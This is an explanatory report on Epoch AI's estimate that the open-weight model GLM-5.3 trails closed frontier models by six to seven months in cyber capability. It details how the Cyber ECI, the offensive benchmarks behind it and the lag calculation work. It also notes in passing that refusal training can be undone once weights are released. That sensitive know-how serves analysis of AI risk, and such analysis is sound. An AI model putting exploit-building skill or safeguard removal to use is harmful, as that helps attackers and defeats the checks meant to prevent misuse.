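# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones in cyber capability: Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months

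## The finding, the model and the terms it uses

On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that, in cybersecurity, the best AI model anyone can download was six to seven months behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. The downloadable model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry published the finding in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares models on the Cyber ECI, an index that combines results from many cybersecurity tests into one number per model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 between two OpenAI models from March and April 2026. Epoch AI therefore counts the six to seven months back from October, not from GLM-5.3's release in August.

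### Open-weight and closed models

Once training has finished, a language model is in essence a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how the model responds to whatever text it receives, and GLM-5.3 has roughly 750 billion of them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters of a closed model stay with its developer, and everyone else reaches the model through a service the developer controls, such as a chat website. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws the line in the same place in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

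Most of a closed model's safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing it, depend on the developer's control of the service. The developer can monitor requests, screen them with a second program, ban accounts, fix weak safeguards, or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy running on someone else's machine. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the weights retain that training when they are released, but AISI points out that someone who has the weights can often undo it easily.

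A developer also cannot take the weights back. It can delete its own download page, but not the copies other people have made. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian IT firm's account of the release, reported 94,403 downloads by 2 September, within days of publication. By then outsiders had made compressed versions, one of which had a further 74,544 downloads. Z.ai's page for the model on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share weights, later showed 410,074 downloads in a single month. These counts probably include many repeat and automated downloads, so the number of separate copies is smaller, but a developer could not recall even a few dozen.

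The same permanence is part of the appeal of open-weight models. An organisation that runs one itself sends no data to the developer, can adapt the model to its own work, pays only for computing, and does not have to worry that the developer will change or retire the model. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights.

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes in full precision, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and 217 gigabytes in its most heavily compressed version, which loses a good deal of quality. A desktop computer costing a little over 10,000 euros can only just load a moderately compressed version. Cornelißen concludes that the model suits hosting companies and firms with their own computing clusters. That conclusion is fair for ordinary programmers, but what stops them is lack of money more than lack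 of permission. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3's equally large predecessor, it downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers, as anyone with the budget can.

The frontier is the highest score that any known model had reached by a given date, so undisclosed models do not count. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it. In AISI's own cyber tests, which go back to 2023, a closed model has always set the frontier.

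### Finding flaws and exploiting them

"Cyber capability" covers two skills that are easily confused. One is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can use to make software do something its makers did not intend. For example, a program might set aside memory for a short piece of text but fail to check the text's length, so that an overlong input spills into memory meant for something else. Finding such a flaw can mean reading through a lot of code that works correctly.

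The other skill is building exploits. An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Exploits range from crude ones that crash the program to serious ones that let an outsider run any code they like on the machine. Getting from a crash to running code is hard, partly because modern software has defences designed to contain this kind of damage.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a weakness and an exploit that uses it. The attacker doesn't have to find the weakness, since other people publish them all the time. A defender can start fixing a flaw as soon as they find it, without building an exploit. But exploits also help defenders, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI partly credits this for the few false alarms that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from the American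 company Anthropic, raised when companies used it to search their own code.

Models do not improve equally at finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a large advance in building exploits, but could not tell how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities, because companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. By contrast, Z.ai acknowledged, as KrASIA reported, that GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code and discovering flaws than at deeper exploitation. A single figure for the lag in "cyber" therefore combines two skills in which open models may lag by different amounts. Most of the tests behind the June version of Epoch AI's index measured exploit-building.

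### Epoch AI and Z.ai

Epoch AI collects and publishes data about the AI industry, including which models exist, how much computing power went into them, where the data centres are and how many chips manufacturers sell. It also runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number for a model's general ability, and the Cyber ECI is a version restricted to cybersecurity. Epoch AI used an earlier form of the Cyber ECI in June 2026 to judge whether Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of Mythos Preview.

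The October finding also belongs to a series of estimates, starting in February 2025, of how far downloadable models trail the best ones. Epoch AI includes them in *Open-weight models*, its list of work on the subject. The earlier estimates concerned general ability, and Lee and Barry's is the one devoted to cybersecurity.

Z.ai is a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI. The Chinese press still calls it Zhipu. The company has released language models in the GLM series since March 2021. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing its shares in Hong Kong, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, which is small for a company competing at this level, though CAISI adds that revenue had doubled every year since 2022. By July 2026 investors valued the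 company at about $65 billion.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the immediate predecessor of GLM-5.3, as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. It designed the model for long-running programming work and released it under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell it with few conditions. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, both in general and in cybersecurity.

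### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, just under two months after GLM-5.2. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. A long and expensive pretraining run on vast amounts of text produces a base model, and post-training then shapes that base model into something that can carry out tasks. Z.ai says in the model card, a technical description published as *GLM-5.3*, that the new model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

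According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its parameters adjusted towards whatever scored well. The tasks resembled real engineering jobs. In one, the model had to find out why a company's training system had slowed down, fix it, and show that the repair had not damaged the output. Z.ai needed more of these practice settings than its staff could write, so it had AI agents build many of them. A separate agent graded the work, and Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

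Sources differ on how deliberately Z.ai developed GLM-5.3's cyber skills. The model card calls them "emergent" and says they developed faster than the company expected. KrASIA also reports that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a specialist security model, and that the skills appeared as the company widened its training on software work. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* says Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's account is consistent with both versions. It says Z.ai added data and tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model improved at this as intended, but Z.ai had not planned for how much better it would also become at exploiting them.

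If that is right, a company can greatly improve its cyber capability within a couple of months, using a base model it already has. GLM-5.3 is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that the lag is fixed or that open-weight developers catch up at a steady pace.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and that only selected security partners would get its most sensitive cyber functions in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's paid service but could not download its weights, so for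 those two weeks it was in practice a closed model.

The company acknowledged on the social network X that once the weights were public, it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model. Cornelißen says that nobody outside the company can judge what the delay accomplished.

The weights came out on 28 August. Cornelißen gives that date, and IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), published the next day, reports that Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August. noze, working from the Hugging Face listing as it stood on 2 September, dates the weights to 25 August. Perhaps Z.ai created the listing a few days before making it public. The difference is too small to affect a lag counted in months.

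GLM-5.3's predecessor was released under the MIT licence. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it sells access to AI models as a service and its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review consists of. According to noze, this condition puts the model outside the usual formal definition of open-source software, which is one reason to prefer the term "open-weight". The condition applies to only a handful of giant cloud companies. It doesn't cover private individuals, small firms or criminal groups running the model on rented machines, and criminal groups would probably ignore it anyway.

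Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in the same week under the plain MIT licence. It has about 320 billion parameters, and by 2 September people had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the large model, which is the one Epoch AI's finding is about.

### The closed models in the comparison

Five closed models serve as the main points of reference for the lag. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, made all of them.

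| Model | Developer | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | General |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | General |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Restricted to partners in Project Glasswing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | By October 2026 | General |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By October 2026 | General |

General access means that the public can use the model through the developer's service, with the developer's safeguards on. For its capability tests, however, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with the outer layer of safeguards disabled, to measure the most the models could do. A closed model's score may therefore describe a version that ordinary customers never get.

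Mythos Preview is an exception in the table. Anthropic considered its ability to build exploits too dangerous for a general release, and instead gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some early test results come from an internal checkpoint, a snapshot saved before training had finished, which Epoch AI found much weaker than the version the partners received on 7 April. Epoch AI uses "Mythos Preview" without qualification to mean the April version.

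The restriction makes "the frontier" in spring 2026 harder to define. Mythos Preview counts towards it because its scores are known, but hardly anyone could use the model. For attackers and for security teams outside Project Glasswing, the strongest closed model available that April was probably GPT-5.5.

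## How the Cyber ECI is calculated

GLM-5.3, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are hard to rank against each other because nobody runs all three on every test. OpenAI publishes results from private exercises, Anthropic publishes results from a partly different set, and the makers of public benchmarks test whichever models they can get access to, so two models may have no benchmark in common.

Comparing models over time is harder still. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. Harder benchmarks then replace the saturated ones, but older models would score close to zero on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives examples of both problems. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on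 FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's far more recent o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

The paper links benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on a mock mathematics competition, and GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition. GPT-4's two scores show how much harder the competition is than the word problems, so the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-5 can be estimated even if they were never given the same test. The ECI does this with many benchmarks at once, 41 as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The *Overview* also says that Google DeepMind funded the paper but has no rights over the index.

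### From a score to a capability

Ho and colleagues start from a simple assumption: a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, except that it stays at 0% while the benchmark is far too hard and at 100% once the benchmark is far too easy. Real scores bend gradually at both ends, so the paper replaces the straight line with an S-shaped logistic curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

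C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and only the gap between them matters. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%.

The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A steep benchmark is good at ranking models of nearly equal ability, but only within a narrow band. Expected scores on ARC-AGI rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. The slope depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can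 do one can probably do most, so the curve is steep.

The formula also works backwards, from a score to a capability:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

In an invented example, a model scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150. Dividing 0.73 by 0.27 gives about 2.7, whose natural logarithm is about 1. Dividing that by the slope gives about 10, and adding the difficulty gives an implied capability of about 160.

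### Fitting all the scores at once

Nobody knows D and a in advance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a circular definition in which models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. This circularity isn't a problem as long as a computer estimates all the values together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, which takes a few seconds.

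"Close" here means that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Suppose the invented model also scores 40% on a harder benchmark, with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 170. That score alone implies a capability of about 166, while the easier benchmark implied 160, so no single capability fits both scores exactly. The sum is smallest at a capability of about 164, where the formula predicts 80% on the easier benchmark and 35% on the harder one. This is nearer to 166 than to 160 because the curve is steeper around 40% than around 73%, so the same error in capability produces a larger error in the predicted score.

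The full quantity that Epoch AI minimises has a second part:

sum of (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × [sum of (a² + D²) over all benchmarks + sum of C² over all models]

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The second part is a regularization term, which adds a small penalty for large values. Epoch AI includes it to make the fitting more efficient, and it also discourages extreme estimates where there is little data. With as many models and benchmarks as Ho and colleagues had, the multiplier in front of the square brackets would be about 0.0004, so the estimate for a model with many scores would depend almost entirely on the squared errors.

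The scale's zero point and unit size can't be determined from the scores. The predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, because the gaps don't change, or if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by choosing values for two models, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale assigns values to the freezing and boiling points of water. In the paper's raw units, the two models were at 1.81 and 2.65.

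An ECI of 160 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A 20-point difference, for example, is as large as the one between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Reducing a model's abilities to one number loses information, and Ho and colleagues checked how much. The single number explained on average 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors followed a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Many cyber benchmarks have far fewer than 25 scores, so we have less reason to trust the fit on them.

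### What changes in the cyber version

Epoch AI also publishes ECIs for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep the general index's estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope, and recalculate only the models' capabilities, using scores from that domain alone. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

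This method does not work for cybersecurity because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks from which to borrow difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI therefore first fits 34 cyber benchmarks together with the general ones. Models tested on both kinds of benchmark link the cyber benchmarks to the general scale. Epoch AI then holds the resulting difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the cyber scores alone. Because the benchmark values are fixed, the part of the penalty that concerns benchmarks is constant and does not affect the estimates.

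A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a domain to get a domain score, compared with four for the general index. Some models, such as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, therefore have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI. If a model has only two results, its score depends entirely on how it did on those two tests, and may be affected by who chose them.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval around each score to show how uncertain it is. The calculation starts with 200 alternative sets of difficulties and slopes from the joint fit. For each set, the program draws ten random samples from a model's cyber results, with replacement, so one sample may include the CyberGym score twice and leave out ExploitBench. It then recalculates the model's capability from each sample. This gives 2,000 estimates, and the interval runs from their 5th percentile to their 95th.

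The method accounts for uncertainty about how hard the benchmarks are and about which of them the model was tested on. It works badly for models with very few scores because the samples repeat the same results. If a model has two results, half of the samples will consist of one result drawn twice. The method also can't detect an error that shifts all of a model's scores in the same direction, as could happen if the developer had tuned the model for this type of test.

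In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) replaced the general index's least-squares fit with a Bayesian one on 4 November, to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Instead of one best value for each unknown, the Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values, each with a probability, and the published ECI is now the average of that range. The new model also lets noise vary between benchmarks and shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%.

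The Cyber ECI still uses the older method for both of its steps. Lee and Barry published their finding on GLM-5.3 before the general ECI changed methods, but anyone who now compares a model's Cyber ECI with its general ECI is comparing scores calculated in two different ways. Epoch AI warns that the cyber fit may lag behind updates to the general one.

The older method has an advantage for cyber scores because it uses squared errors, which can handle scores of exactly 0% or 100% without adjustment. The Bayesian model describes scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce those values, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% or 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Mythos Preview, for example, has a perfect score on a cyber benchmark of flawed financial programs.

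### The tests in the index

Epoch AI built the first Cyber ECI for its June article on Mythos Preview, from about fifteen benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Where the scores came from |
|---|---|---|
| AISI capture-the-flag suites | Break into prepared targets, at four levels of difficulty | AISI |
| Cybench | Solve 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks | Public leaderboard |
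| InterCode-CTF | Solve capture-the-flag tasks | Lyptus Research |
| OpenAI CTF | Solve capture-the-flag tasks of the hardest tier | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | Crash software, given a description of the flaw | Mostly the public leaderboard |
| ExploitBench | Gain as much control as possible through flaws in a browser component | The benchmark's published runs |
| ExploitGym | Run code of its own through a described flaw | The benchmark's paper |
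| CVE-Bench | Exploit flaws in web applications | OpenAI |
| SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain | Anthropic |
| XBOW-Web | Exploit flaws in websites | XBOW, a security company |
| AISI cyber ranges | Carry out a long attack on a simulated network | AISI |
| OpenAI cyber ranges | The same, on 15 private networks | OpenAI |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a whole attack scenario | The models' developers |
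| CTI-REALM | Write rules that detect attacks | Mostly a Microsoft paper |
| NL2Bash | Turn plain instructions into computer commands | Lyptus Research |

The count of fifteen includes each family of tests as one benchmark. Epoch AI entered AISI's four difficulty levels and two ranges separately, which, with OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks entered as two benchmarks, brings the total to twenty. It split OpenAI's tasks because OpenAI rebuilt its test setup between o3 and GPT-5, and the old and new scores aren't comparable. If the later figure of 34 also includes such entries separately, the index has grown by 14 benchmarks rather than 19.

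The result depends on how Epoch AI divides the tests into benchmarks. The ECI treats a benchmark's average score as a single observation, whether the benchmark has forty tasks or a thousand. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding data. Separating AISI's four levels is more justified because they differ in difficulty, but this still gives one institute's exercises a lot of influence. Epoch AI considered treating each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws as its own benchmark but decided against it.

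In a capture-the-flag task, the solver must break into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden string. Many of the tests take this form, partly because success is easy to check. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's ranges give partial credit for the steps completed, while CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, counts only complete successes. In June, the best score on CyScenarioBench was 36.7%, by Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, and two models from other companies scored zero.

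CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all use vulnerabilities from real software, but they differ in what the model has to do. CyberGym has 1,507 old vulnerabilities, and the model only has to write an input that crashes the program. To confirm that the input triggers the right vulnerability, the testers also run it on the repaired version, which should not crash. ExploitBench has 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It scores models on 16 levels of control, the highest being the ability to run any code, and keeps the software's standard defences on. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities in V8, in the core of the Linux operating system and in ordinary programs. It turns the standard defences off, but models get credit only if they run their own code.

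Only one of the fifteen tests in the June Cyber ECI, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is devoted to defence. In it, the model reads reports about how attackers operate and writes rules to detect that behaviour in a company's activity logs, and is scored on how well the rules work. The June index was therefore in practice a measure of offensive skill, and a lag on it does not measure a lag in the ability to defend a network.

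The benchmarks also differ in how many attempts they allow. Most use the average success rate of a single attempt. SCONE-Bench counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, and OpenAI allows twelve attempts at its capture-the-flag tasks and sixteen at its ranges. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in twelve independent attempts about 72% of the time. These differences do little harm to the index so long as every model on a benchmark gets the same number of attempts, because the extra attempts only lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

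### Correcting flawed benchmarks

Some benchmarks contain tasks that no model could complete. The logistic curve assumes that a sufficiently capable model approaches 100%, so impossible tasks would make the strongest models look weaker than they are. Epoch AI corrects for this by estimating the highest achievable score and rescaling the results against it.

About 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to identify the flaw, so Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum score. A score of 76% would count as 80%. Epoch AI suspects that this correction is too small because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. A model can therefore crash the program in a different way and receive no credit. Anthropic reported that the best models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts.

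ExploitGym needs a much larger correction. Its makers did not check that every flaw could be used to run code, and they told Epoch AI privately that perhaps 60–70% can. Epoch AI set the maximum score at 65%, or about 584 of the 898 tasks. A hypothetical model that solved 200 tasks would have a raw score of 22% and an adjusted score of 34%. The 65% is an informed guess, but Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

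Defective benchmarks are not rare. Announcing Epoch AI's latest benchmark reviews in October, Mantell and Stewart reported that one benchmark was graded as verified and three as flawed, while four more had too little published information for a verdict.

### Saturation

Epoch AI combines benchmarks to deal with saturation. Many of the tests people had used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated and showed little difference between the two models. The gap became obvious in June, when Epoch AI included ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were new and hard.

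The formula shows why the older tests had stopped helping. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an improvement from 73% to 75% corresponds to about one point of capability, while an improvement from 95% to 97% corresponds to more than five. Near the top of the curve, a few lucky successes or badly worded tasks can therefore look like a big difference in ability, or hide one. The least-squares fit gives such scores little influence, so the ranking of the best models depends on the tests that are still hard, and there may be only a handful. In eWeek's figures from Z.ai's launch, for example, GLM-5.3 and two American rivals were within one percentage point of each other on CyberGym, but Mythos 5 scored more than 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

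An index built this way needs a steady supply of harder tests. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* reports that models are solving a growing share of the established offensive benchmarks, and Irregular has responded by testing models on real systems. But when hardly any model does well on a new benchmark, nearly all its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit then probably overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. The estimate should improve as stronger models arrive.

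Epoch AI found in June that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test that rewards a model for finding flaws and then exploiting them, and Mythos 5 already caused a crash in 80% of the test's cases. More benchmarks of exploitation would not fill this gap. If open-weight models are closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, as Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 suggests, the index could easily fail to show it.

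### Scores from developers' reports

A company that tests its own model can publish only the flattering results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says this could bias the index, and that Epoch AI guards against it by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which also publish unflattering results.

That answer works well for the general index but less well for the Cyber ECI. Epoch AI ran none of the tests behind the cyber scores in the June version. Scores for five of the fifteen benchmarks came entirely from the models' developers. The rest came from AISI, public leaderboards, the benchmarks' makers and other outsiders, so the second safeguard applies to most of the index. For XBOW's private benchmark, Epoch AI read the scores off a chart of six models and could not confirm any further details.

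Relying on published results also leaves gaps. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a range no other model had completed, one of AISI's two, in three out of ten attempts. Epoch AI could not use this result because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. An open-weight model also has no score on OpenAI's private exercises unless OpenAI tests it, so the Cyber ECIs of open-weight and closed models may be based on rather different sets of tests. The joint fit is designed to handle this, but it assumes that a model's ability carries over from one cyber test to another.

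A developer can also train a model for particular benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its ability. Epoch AI has no remedy for this. In its current FAQ, though not in the June version, Epoch AI says it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the gap between open-weight and closed models "could be understated". If that holds in cyber, the true lag is longer than six to seven months. This is probably a more serious problem than selective reporting, because independent testing catches selective reporting but doesn't correct for training aimed at the benchmarks.

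### Progress in different fields

As Epoch AI states, the domain indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at cybersecurity than at mathematics, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

This happens because the joint fit gives each model a single capability, which has to account for both its general and its cyber scores. Suppose every developer's models began to improve at cyber twice as fast as at everything else. Cyber scores would rise quickly while the models' overall capability rose more slowly, and the fit would tend to reconcile the two by giving the cyber benchmarks steeper slopes. The Cyber ECI would then rise at about the usual rate and wouldn't show the acceleration.

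The scaling preserves differences between models within a domain, so Epoch AI can still detect a sudden jump by one model, as it did with Mythos Preview, or a family of models that goes from below average to above average in a subject. The lag of open-weight models is also measured within one domain. Epoch AI compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on the same cyber scale and counts the time between them, so stretching or shrinking the whole scale would not change the number of months.

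## How Epoch turns index scores into months

Lee and Barry turned a Cyber ECI into a lag by looking for when the best closed models scored about as well as GLM-5.3 does. Mantell and Stewart give the scores behind the finding, and Epoch AI's data on the general index include the exact release dates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Cyber ECI | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 5 March 2026 |
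| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 160 | Announced 14 August 2026, weights 28 August |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 23 April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 165 | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 | By October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 171 | By October 2026 |

GLM-5.3 is three points above OpenAI's March model, two points below its April model, and 11 points below the two leaders.

Mantell and Stewart report the scores as single numbers and advise caution because some, which they don't identify, come from only a few tests. A score can be based on just two results, so one unusual result could move it by several points. The general index's 90% intervals give a rough idea of the likely error. They run from 154.6 to 158.4 for GPT-5.4 and from 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5, or about two to three points either way. Cyber scores are usually based on fewer results, so their intervals are probably wider.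 GLM-5.3's place in the table therefore depends on differences of two and three points, which are about as large as the likely error in any one score.

### When closed models passed 160

None of the closed models in the table scored exactly 160. If no other closed model came in between, the frontier stood at 157 from 5 March, then rose to 165 on 7 April without ever being at 160. One way to get a date anyway is to assume that the frontier rose in a straight line between two releases:

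date = earlier release + (160 − earlier score) / (later score − earlier score) × days between the releases

The dates below are reconstructed from the published scores and are not Epoch AI's own working. Mythos Preview came out 33 days after GPT-5.4 and scores eight points higher. A score of 160 is three eighths of the way from GPT-5.4's score to Mythos Preview's, so linear interpolation gives a date of 17 March. GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4 and scores five points higher. A score of 160 is three fifths of the way between those two, which gives 3 April.

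Epoch AI published the finding on 16 October, 7.0 months after 17 March and 6.4 months after 3 April. Both figures fit the published range. Mantell and Stewart could have reached the same range without interpolating, by counting back from October to March (seven months) and April (six).

### Counting to October or to August

GLM-5.3 was already two months old by October. Barry knew this, since *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the model to August. The October count measures how far back from the day of writing one has to go to find closed models no better than the best open-weight one. A count that stops in August measures how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, which is what "lag" ordinarily means.

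The table gives the result in months for each plausible starting date and each plausible end date.

| Start of the count | To the announcement, 14 August | To the weights, 28 August | To publication, 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March: GPT-5.4, the last model in the table below 160 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 17 March: straight line to Mythos Preview | 4.9 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 3 April: straight line to GPT-5.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
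| 7 April: Mythos Preview, the first model above 160 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 23 April: GPT-5.5, the first generally available model above 160 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The choice of end date affects the result most. Moving it from the announcement to publication adds 2.1 months to every row, while estimates of the starting date differ by at most 1.6 months. By the interpolated dates, GLM-5.3 was about four and a half to five months behind when Z.ai announced it.

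The October count also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. If Lee and Barry had written on 14 August, the same scores would have given them a lag of less than five months. If GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, the count had grown to between 8.0 and 8.6 months by then. One remedy is to average over a longer period, as Epoch AI does in its general-ability comparison, which covers the months since January 2026.

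Counting between release dates avoids the problem. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb counts the months between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. By this method, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on a general-ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The same method applied to GLM-5.3's Cyber ECI gives 4.2 months to the model's announcement, or 4.7 to the release of its weights. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 also compares release dates, so Epoch AI's figure needs to be converted to a count ending in August before the two can be compared.

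A count between releases covers only levels that an open-weight model has already reached. GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos Preview by Epoch AI's scores, so in October the lag at Mythos Preview's level was known only to be at least 6.3 months. On 29 September, however, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. If they are right, the lag at that level was only a little over four months, counted to GLM-5.3's announcement. The disagreement is about how close a model must be to count as having caught up, and the index can't settle that because its margin of error is several points.

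The October count is the right one for judging how outdated the best downloadable model is today, while the August count is better for estimating how long it will be before anyone can download a dangerous ability that a closed model has just shown. Readers could easily take Epoch AI's headline, that open-weight models "are 6-7 months behind", to mean either.

### Why months are safer than points

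Unlike the estimate in months, the 11-point gap between GLM-5.3 and the leaders doesn't depend on release dates, but it does depend on the scale. If Epoch AI had fixed GPT-5 at 170 rather than 150, and kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, the same gap would be 22 points.

More drastic changes are possible too. A rescaling preserves order if a model that scored higher than another before still scores higher afterwards. Write F(t) for the frontier at time t and g for any such rescaling. Then

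g(F(t)) ≥ g(160) exactly when F(t) ≥ 160

so the first date on which a closed model reached GLM-5.3's level is the same on both scales. The lag between that date and any chosen end date is the same as well.

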